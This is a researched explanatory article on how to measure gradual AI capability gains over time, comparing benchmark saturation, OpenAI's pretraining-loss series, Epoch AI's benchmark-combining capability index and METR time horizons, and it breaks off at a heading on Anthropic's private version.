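# Measuring gradual gains in AI capability consistently over time

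## Why gains between breakthroughs are hard to measure

An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well and gives it the tools it needs. Developers, researchers and governments try to measure capability to compare systems and to see how fast the field is moving. Judging the pace is harder, because it needs a measure that keeps its meaning over years as the systems change a great deal.

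Some advances are obvious without a test, such as the ability of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, to hold a fluent conversation. Most new models are smaller steps. They beat their predecessors on most tests, but it remains unclear how much better they are and whether each gain is larger than the one before.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how wide the uncertainty can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, compared with about six hours for GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The low end would mean no progress since GPT-5.2, and the high end would mean an elevenfold jump.

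### How developers build a language model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which developers build in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text a model processes, often a word or part of one. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a dependable assistant.

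Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists several results of post-training, including the ability to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant.

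Developers disagree about how much each stage contributes to a model's capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and later techniques as ways of drawing it out, though he grants that newer methods make this distinction less clear. He also grants that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raised capability without making models better at predicting text. Gains can therefore come from either stage, and testing only the base model will miss some of them.

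### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. For years companies showed progress by running their models on benchmarks in mathematics, law or summarising, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. One of the most popular was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from virology to formal logic, on which random guessing scores 25%.

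According to Lee, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the number. Scores rose little after 2023 because the test had little room left for improvement, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI progress almost stopped. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them.

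The practical maximum score on MMLU is about 93%, because some of its questions and answers are faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test contain errors, such as a wrong answer marked as right, two right answers, or an unclear question. A model can still score above 93% if it matches faulty answers by luck or because it saw them in training. In professional law and formal logic, models sometimes scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence of memorised answers. The errors also change how models rank. In virology, where 57% of the checked questions were faulty, the largest Llama 3.1 model moved from 16th place to first once the faulty questions were removed.

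Whether a gap of a few points between two models counts as real depends on how much noise we assume the scores contain. The usual standard error for a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which covers only the luck of which questions are on the test. On a test of 10,000 questions (MMLU is somewhat larger), this makes models scoring 88% and 93% clearly different, because any gap above about 0.8 points is significant at the 95% level. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies a much stricter rule. It replaces n with its square root, so 10,000 questions count as 100 and the gap has to exceed about 8 points. The paper does this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating its comparison of 60, so the rule is a poor guide to the true noise in any single test. Faulty questions are a better reason to distrust late gains on MMLU. More than 6% of its questions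 are faulty, and GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by only 1.5 points, a gain small enough that it could be due to progress, memorisation or chance.

MMLU is a typical case of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues find that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied are saturated, and that older benchmarks are saturated more often. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. In practice, their index doesn't reliably distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling.

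Test makers respond with harder tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. Scores on the new tests are not comparable with scores on the old ones, so, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues, they can't be used to draw a long trend line. Epoch AI's data on three mathematics tests illustrate the problem. The original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong students. GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on the harder FrontierMath. We can't tell from these percentages whether going from 1% to 87% on the mock competition is a bigger advance than going from zero to 25% on FrontierMath.

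### A ranking is not a scale

If a test is sound, scores on the same questions show which of two models is better. Measuring how much better requires a scale with equal steps, so that a gain of a given number of points represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

Which of two gains looks larger can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test and another from 98% to 99%. The first gain is ten times larger in percentage points, but it removes only a fifth of the model's errors, while the second removes half. Statisticians often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and on that scale the second gain is also larger, at 0.70 compared with 0.41. Someone who checks every answer by hand may care more about the ten extra right answers in a hundred, while someone who lets the system run unattended may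 care more about the halved error rate.

Epoch AI designed its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the task length in METR's measure. The same series of models therefore follows a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on METR's scale. One objection to all such scales is that their makers can stretch them at will.

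### What a measure would need

A measure of gradual progress has five requirements to meet.

1. It needs a range wide enough for old and new models. Pachocki remarks that it would make little sense to give GPT-2 or GPT-3 most modern benchmarks, and that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the ones from their day.

2. Its steps need a known meaning, both relative to one another and in the world. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, start from the complaint that scores have risen fast while their real-world meaning remains unclear. An ECI value is abstract in just this way until someone converts it into expected results on particular tests. Hours of human work are easier to picture.

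3. It has to allow comparison between developers. This is awkward for any figure that a company computes on its own data. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that developers cut text into tokens differently and train on different material, which changes their prediction scores. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki himself lists the problem first among the weaknesses of his proposal.

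4. It should come with stated uncertainty. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was uncomfortably wide, but it told readers how little weight the estimate would bear. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. Epoch AI has since rebuilt its index on a Bayesian statistical model, and better-justified error estimates are one of the benefits that Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives for the change.

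5. It has to resist gaming. Developers can tune a model to do well on known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Secret questions are the obvious defence. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate about as readily as public ones, though only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, and a test can saturate honestly. The pressure would grow if a limit hung on the number. Kaplan raises this worry about prediction error by way of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports.

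These requirements conflict. A measure that covers models as old as GPT-2 may give a buyer little information about how well a model would do any job, and one that closely resembles real work is expensive to run and soon needs new tasks.

There are five competing views on how to measure gradual gains. OpenAI favours pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Epoch AI would statistically combine many benchmarks into one scale, using each for the range of ability where it still separates models. METR measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Others would report a profile of separate scores, because a single number wouldn't show that a model is far stronger in mathematics than in other fields. Still others would set tests aside and track what a given result costs, or how much useful work AI systems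 produce.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until recently, measuring gradual gains mattered mostly to forecasters and people choosing between products. It became a policy issue in autumn 2026, as leaders of AI companies began to call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Pacing requires measuring how fast capabilities advance, but in September the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three indicators that Anthropic proposed the same month: how much of its own AI research its model Claude carries out (Claude led 26% of the work), how well the company supervises its AI agents, and how much computing power goes to safety. These indicators track the process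 of building AI but don't measure how much more capable each new model is.

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, then gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

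## The case for pretraining loss

For years, OpenAI's researchers have tracked their pretraining progress with a single number, the pretraining loss, and Pachocki wants other developers to report it too. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects the loss to stay informative after today's benchmarks no longer are.

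### How loss and perplexity work

To measure loss, a developer runs a base model through a body of unseen text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The average over all N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

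L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is token number i, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it.

Suppose the next three tokens in a program are a closing bracket, a keyword and a variable name, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The three losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. The variable name accounts for about three-quarters of the total, so a few hard tokens can make up most of the score.

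Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of options:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, which is the loss. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.69, and the much newer GPT-6.2's loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.14. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

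Pachocki also calls a pretrained model a compressor, because a good predictor can be used to shrink a file. Standard coding methods store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so more predictable tokens take less space. A text takes about 1.43 bits per token at GPT-3.5's loss and about 1.10 at GPT-6.2's, which makes the compressed file 23% smaller.

### Why better prediction might bring new abilities

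Code offers the easiest example of how prediction could lead to ability. A file might define a function and then check that it returns 42 for a certain input. A model that has learned only the syntax can predict that a number comes next, but to put most of its probability on 42, a model has to work out what the function returns. Models learn brackets, keywords and stock phrases early, so a growing share of the remaining loss comes from tokens like the 42, and reducing it requires a better understanding of the text.

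Pachocki argues that even reasoning models, which developers create in post-training, build on an ability that came from pretraining. He says GPT-4 was already good at using chain-of-thought reasoning, which prompted OpenAI to draw the ability out with targeted training. On his account, earlier models also gained new abilities as OpenAI worked to build better predictors. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

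Tests of openly available models also point to a close link between prediction error and capability. Across models that differ in size, tokeniser and training data, average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as compression improves, with a correlation of around −0.95 in each field tested. Perplexity also predicts how well models of any size learn multiple-choice tasks from examples. These results give people other than engineers reason to care about prediction error, but they don't show that an unfamiliar ability will appear at any particular loss.

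### OpenAI's published series

The test data for OpenAI's figures is the company's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Code is full of repeated names and rigid syntax, which helps explain why the losses are so low.

The table gives the main values. Those for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 come from Kaplan's article, as reported by IT之家. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

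| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | – |
| GPT-6.2 | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
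| Unreleased internal model | about 0.73 | 2.08 | – |
| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki also says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8.

Pretraining loss improved very unevenly. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years newer than GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, and that GPT-5.5 scored close to the much older GPT-4.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. While loss was flat, OpenAI's models still became far more capable through post-training, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

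The mathematics results are Pachocki's best evidence. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and then solutions began to come one after another. Reasoning models already existed during that year, so post-training alone had apparently not been enough to solve the problems.

But thezvi objects that this doesn't prove the lower loss caused the jump. Nearly everything about AI systems improves over time, so any two measures of them tend to move together. During the same months, OpenAI could also have improved its post-training or let its models think for longer. A fairer test would give several base models with different losses the same post-training and thinking time, then see which of them solved the problems. Without such a test, the episode is good evidence that better pretraining helped, but we can't tell how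 much of the jump came from it.

Nobody could have predicted the new abilities from the curve, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, said that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand, and he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the window from 0.68 to 0.70. His forecast therefore covers only when to expect surprises. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain fitted to 2026, the internal model's successors would get from 0.73 to that window in about two to four months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, they would take one and a half to two and a half years.

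Low loss also doesn't guarantee accuracy, a point PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. A model lowers its loss by matching the text, including its mistakes. If programmers at a company keep making the same error, the best predictor of their code will expect that error. Pachocki accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, but he thinks it matters because a fall in perplexity tends to bring abilities that nobody was testing for.

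### Why loss may outlast benchmarks

Benchmark answers are usually marked right or wrong, while loss also measures partial progress. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 5%, its loss on that token falls by 1.6 nats, even if its top guess is still wrong. Loss can therefore show improvement long before a model succeeds at a task it used to fail, and the same test can compare weak and strong models. OpenAI's code was hard enough in 2022 to leave GPT-3.5 much room to improve, and in late 2026 loss on that code still distinguishes GPT-6.2 from the internal model.

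Loss also measures the results of research regardless of whether people or AI produced them. Pachocki expects AI to contribute more and more to the design of pretraining, and he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Counting the tasks AI has taken over from human researchers could miss the importance of a single brilliant idea about pretraining, but loss would reflect it as soon as a model trained with it was ready. Loss also has an advantage over computing power, which regulators have often used to single out advanced models. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, notes that much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit or measure based on computing power alone would miss those gains.

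Researchers inside a laboratory can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan notes. A developer can check the loss during training, without first building the tools and prompts that a realistic test of an AI agent needs.

OpenAI's series begins only with GPT-3.5, though, and extending it backwards would be misleading. In a footnote, Pachocki explains that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on, and he suggests comparing them with modern models on general text instead. So the choice of test data can determine which models look good. A company could improve its loss on code by training on more code, with little benefit to the model's knowledge of medicine or law. OpenAI had a good reason to choose its own codebase, since its researchers rely on that number most, but a measure for the whole industry would need a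 wider range of text.

### The unknown floor

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss. One programmer may call a variable "count" where another would call it "total", and the earlier code may contain no clue about which name comes next. Loss therefore has two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, meaning the uncertainty that would remain for the best possible predictor. D is the model's avoidable error, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Better models have a lower D, while H stays the same. OpenAI doesn't know how large H is for its code, and Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal.

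This matters because the same fall in loss can be a small or a large part of what was left to gain. If loss goes from L₁ to L₂, the share of the avoidable error that disappears is:

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ − H)

The table below applies the formula to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to a future step from GPT-6.2 to the edge of Pachocki's window. The floors are assumptions.

| Assumed floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
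|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 38% |

With no floor, the two steps remove equal shares of the avoidable error. With a floor of 0.6, the second step removes nearly twice as large a share as the first, although it is smaller on the graph. Loss therefore lacks the equal steps that a good scale needs, and correcting for this requires knowing the floor. Developers can estimate a floor by training models of many sizes and working out where the curve would level off, but the estimate depends on the shape of curve they assume and applies only to one set of text and one tokeniser.

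Near the floor, the curve will flatten even if AI is still improving quickly. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss at that stage to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That would follow if the last avoidable errors are the ones that take the most understanding to fix. This is a reasonable guess, but some of those errors could equally come from obscure facts or the odd habits of one company's programmers, which a model could learn without becoming generally more intelligent. People who read only the raw curve could mistake the flattening for a slowdown, as they might with a saturated benchmark.

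### Comparing one developer with another

Loss per token depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. One developer's tokeniser might cut a file of 12,000 bytes (a byte stores one letter or symbol of ordinary code) into 4,000 tokens of 3 bytes each, while another's cuts it into 3,000 tokens of 4 bytes. If both models predict the file equally well, each with a total loss of 3,200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.07. The second model looks much worse only because it had to predict more text at each step. That gap of 0.27 is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2.

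Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves the problem:

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

Here b is the average number of bytes per token, and dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Both models in the example score 0.385 bits per byte. Models with the same loss per token can also differ in bits per byte. If two models both have a loss of 0.8 per token, the one with 3-byte tokens scores 0.385 bits per byte and the one with 4-byte tokens scores 0.289, so the second is the better predictor.

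Microsoft has already made one comparison that didn't need the conversion, by running its base model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test code with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, or a perplexity of about 2.27, in a statement that thezvi quotes. Suleyman places this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so he considers the numbers directly comparable.

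The comparison shows that rival companies can put their models on one loss scale if they are willing to share a test. It may still be a little unfair to Microsoft. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, they will have been trained on code that uses its internal libraries and naming conventions, which would be new to MAI-2 Base. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the data a special case and says that wider comparisons will need other test sets, and perhaps measurement in bits per byte. Companies would have to agree on text that none of them had trained on, and then keep it out of their training data for years.

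### Is the shape of the curve real?

According to thezvi, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape, a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall, is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small.

A change of tokeniser may explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokeniser called cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has about twice as many different tokens. OpenAI's figures may not correct for the switch. If the new tokens were, say, 5% longer on this code, a model that predicted it exactly as well as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a bigger improvement than it appears. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026, because it happened well before. For a tokeniser alone to produce a fall from 0.90 to 0.76,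 OpenAI would have had to change it again and make the average token about 16% shorter.

The small size of the test set probably doesn't explain the fall. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all in much the same way. Suppose the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of a model's average loss would be 0.02, about as large as a year's progress before 2026. The later fall of around 0.14 would still stand out clearly. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be somewhat larger, but noise is much more likely to hide the slow progress of the earlier years than to produce the later fall.

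Repeated use of the same data is a more serious concern. Pachocki favours perplexity partly because many research teams have worked hard to improve it and have kept getting more capable models by doing so. But when researchers choose among many designs by testing them on one small body of code, they will sometimes pick a design that happens to suit that code. Some of the published improvement might then disappear on fresh text. Microsoft's result doesn't settle this, because it comes from the same test. OpenAI could settle it by running its old and new base models on a second data set that it has never used to make decisions.

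There is good evidence besides the loss curve that OpenAI's pretraining did stall. In October 2025, more than a year before OpenAI published its losses, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models. Epoch AI's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6.

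On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a similar account of the steep part in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then scaled up quickly on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

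OpenAI's explanation is broadly consistent with this. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

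## The case for one scale built from many benchmarks

Benchmarks capture the effects of post-training, which pretraining loss misses, but each one stops being useful within a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) propose combining benchmarks into one scale that can outlast any of them. If some models have taken both an old test and a harder new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so all scores from either test can go on the same scale. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI uses the method for its ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks and has public code.

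### How shared tests link models

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The designers estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Ho and colleagues do the same with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. They use average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions and would otherwise have been left out.

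Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither takes the other's test. We can't tell from these scores how far apart the models are. Then a third model takes both tests and scores 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. If a model scores 82% on a test 10 points below its capability and 18% on a test 10 points above it, the hard test is 20 points more difficult than the easy one. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one.

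### The formula

The simplest assumption would be that a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability. But scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line has to bend at both ends. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise around that point.

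For a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.15, and a model with a capability of 140, α(C − D) is 0.15 × (−5) = −0.75, which the logistic function converts to 32%.

| Capability | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −0.75 | 32% |
| 150 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 160 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 170 | 3.75 | 98% |

A rise in capability from 140 to 150 raises the score from 32% to 68%, while an equal rise from 160 to 170 raises it only from 90% to 98%. The formula therefore corrects for the apparent slowdown near saturation.

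Turning the formula round gives a capability estimate from a score s:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

The logarithm in this formula is the log-odds. On this benchmark, an error of one percentage point moves the estimate by about 0.3 points when the score is near 68% and by about 3 points when it is near 98%. A test therefore provides little information about models that have nearly mastered it, and the fit relies mostly on harder tests for those models.

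Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes 13 points. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models of similar capability, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range.

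Guessing and faulty questions complicate this, because real scores often run between limits other than 0% and 100%. In an analysis of WeirdML's second version, Epoch AI rescaled the raw scores before fitting the curve:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

MMLU has a guessing rate of 25% and a practical maximum of about 93%, so this adjustment puts the midpoint at a raw score of 59%. Without it, a model that guessed every answer would appear to have some ability.

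### Why the scale needs two fixed points

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by searching for the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones, which takes a few seconds in the Rosetta Stone paper. The scores of models tested on more than one benchmark also determine the slopes. If two models' log-odds differ by 1 on one benchmark and by 2 on another, the second benchmark has twice the slope of the first.

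The scores can't determine where the scale's zero is or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves C − D unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope α leaves α(C − D) unchanged. The expected scores stay the same in both cases, so the data fit equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zeros and unit sizes.

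Fixing two values sets the scale's zero point and unit, which are otherwise arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. Twenty ECI points are therefore the gap between two models released a little under 14 months apart. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

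### How well the method predicts

The paper's data set has 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would do little to link the benchmarks. Even so, about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. There are about five scores for each of the 253 unknown values to be estimated.

The formula explains an average of 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are only moderately impressive because the formula was fitted to the same scores.

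A better test uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete and were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had tested to work out how capability converts into time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Predictions from the combined scale explained 85% of the variation in time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The general upward trend in AI inflates both figures, so the gap between them suggests that combining benchmarks adds information. Six benchmarks predicted time horizons better than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each had at most 13 models to compare.

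The common scale also allows long-range forecasts. In the paper's units, GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year. Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, which the authors convert into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so an error of 0.1 in the capability score changes the estimated time horizon by about 45%. I would therefore put more weight on the capability forecast than on the time horizon.

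Ho and colleagues tested such a forecast on past data by extending the trend from September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as a hard case. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

Later ECI scores provide a rough check on the new forecast. The forecast rate is equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year, so the best score should have risen by about 11 points between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026. It rose by 12.5. The difference is well within the uncertainty of Fable 5's score, but the comparison covers only ten months of a three-year forecast.

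Ho and colleagues also use the scale to estimate how quickly training methods are improving. They find that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The plausible range is wide, from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall, largely because they had only three families of Llama models to work out how capability depends on computing power.

### What the Bayesian version adds

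The original method gives one best estimate for each AI model. The current ECI uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values and the probability of each. Epoch AI reports the average as the model's score, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of the probability.

The fit starts by treating every capability within a very wide range as equally likely, and it uses no information about a model's release date, developer or computing power. So if newer models score higher, it isn't because the method assumed they would.

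The new version also handles noise better. Some benchmarks give more erratic results than others, so each has its own noise level, v. The expected spread of real scores around an expected score μ is:

standard deviation = 2v√(μ(1 − μ))

When v is 0.1, the spread is 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2.8 points around 98%. A five-point miss is therefore ordinary when the expected score is near 50% but unusual when it is near 100%. The original method, least squares, treats both misses as equally large. It also can't estimate which benchmarks are noisier and give them less weight.

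To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after adjustment. Four scores of 99% on easy tests wouldn't be enough, because they would put a lower bound on the model's capability but almost no upper bound.

Epoch AI published the scores below using data from 1 September 2026, before GPT-6.2 was released. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the data.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
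|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
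| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, and each interval is about six points wide, so we can't tell which is best. Their order may be a little more certain than the overlap suggests, because some errors would move all four scores together. All four are clearly ahead of GPT-5.

The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixed them. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. This helps explain why GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, has an interval only about two points wide, while much stronger and much weaker models have wider ones.

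The index also provides another way to compare Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR found hard to measure precisely, with GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 scores 1.7 points higher. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so at that rate Opus 4.6's time horizon would be about 26% longer. This is much less than the doubling in METR's central estimates, but it falls within METR's wide interval.

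### Anthropic's private version

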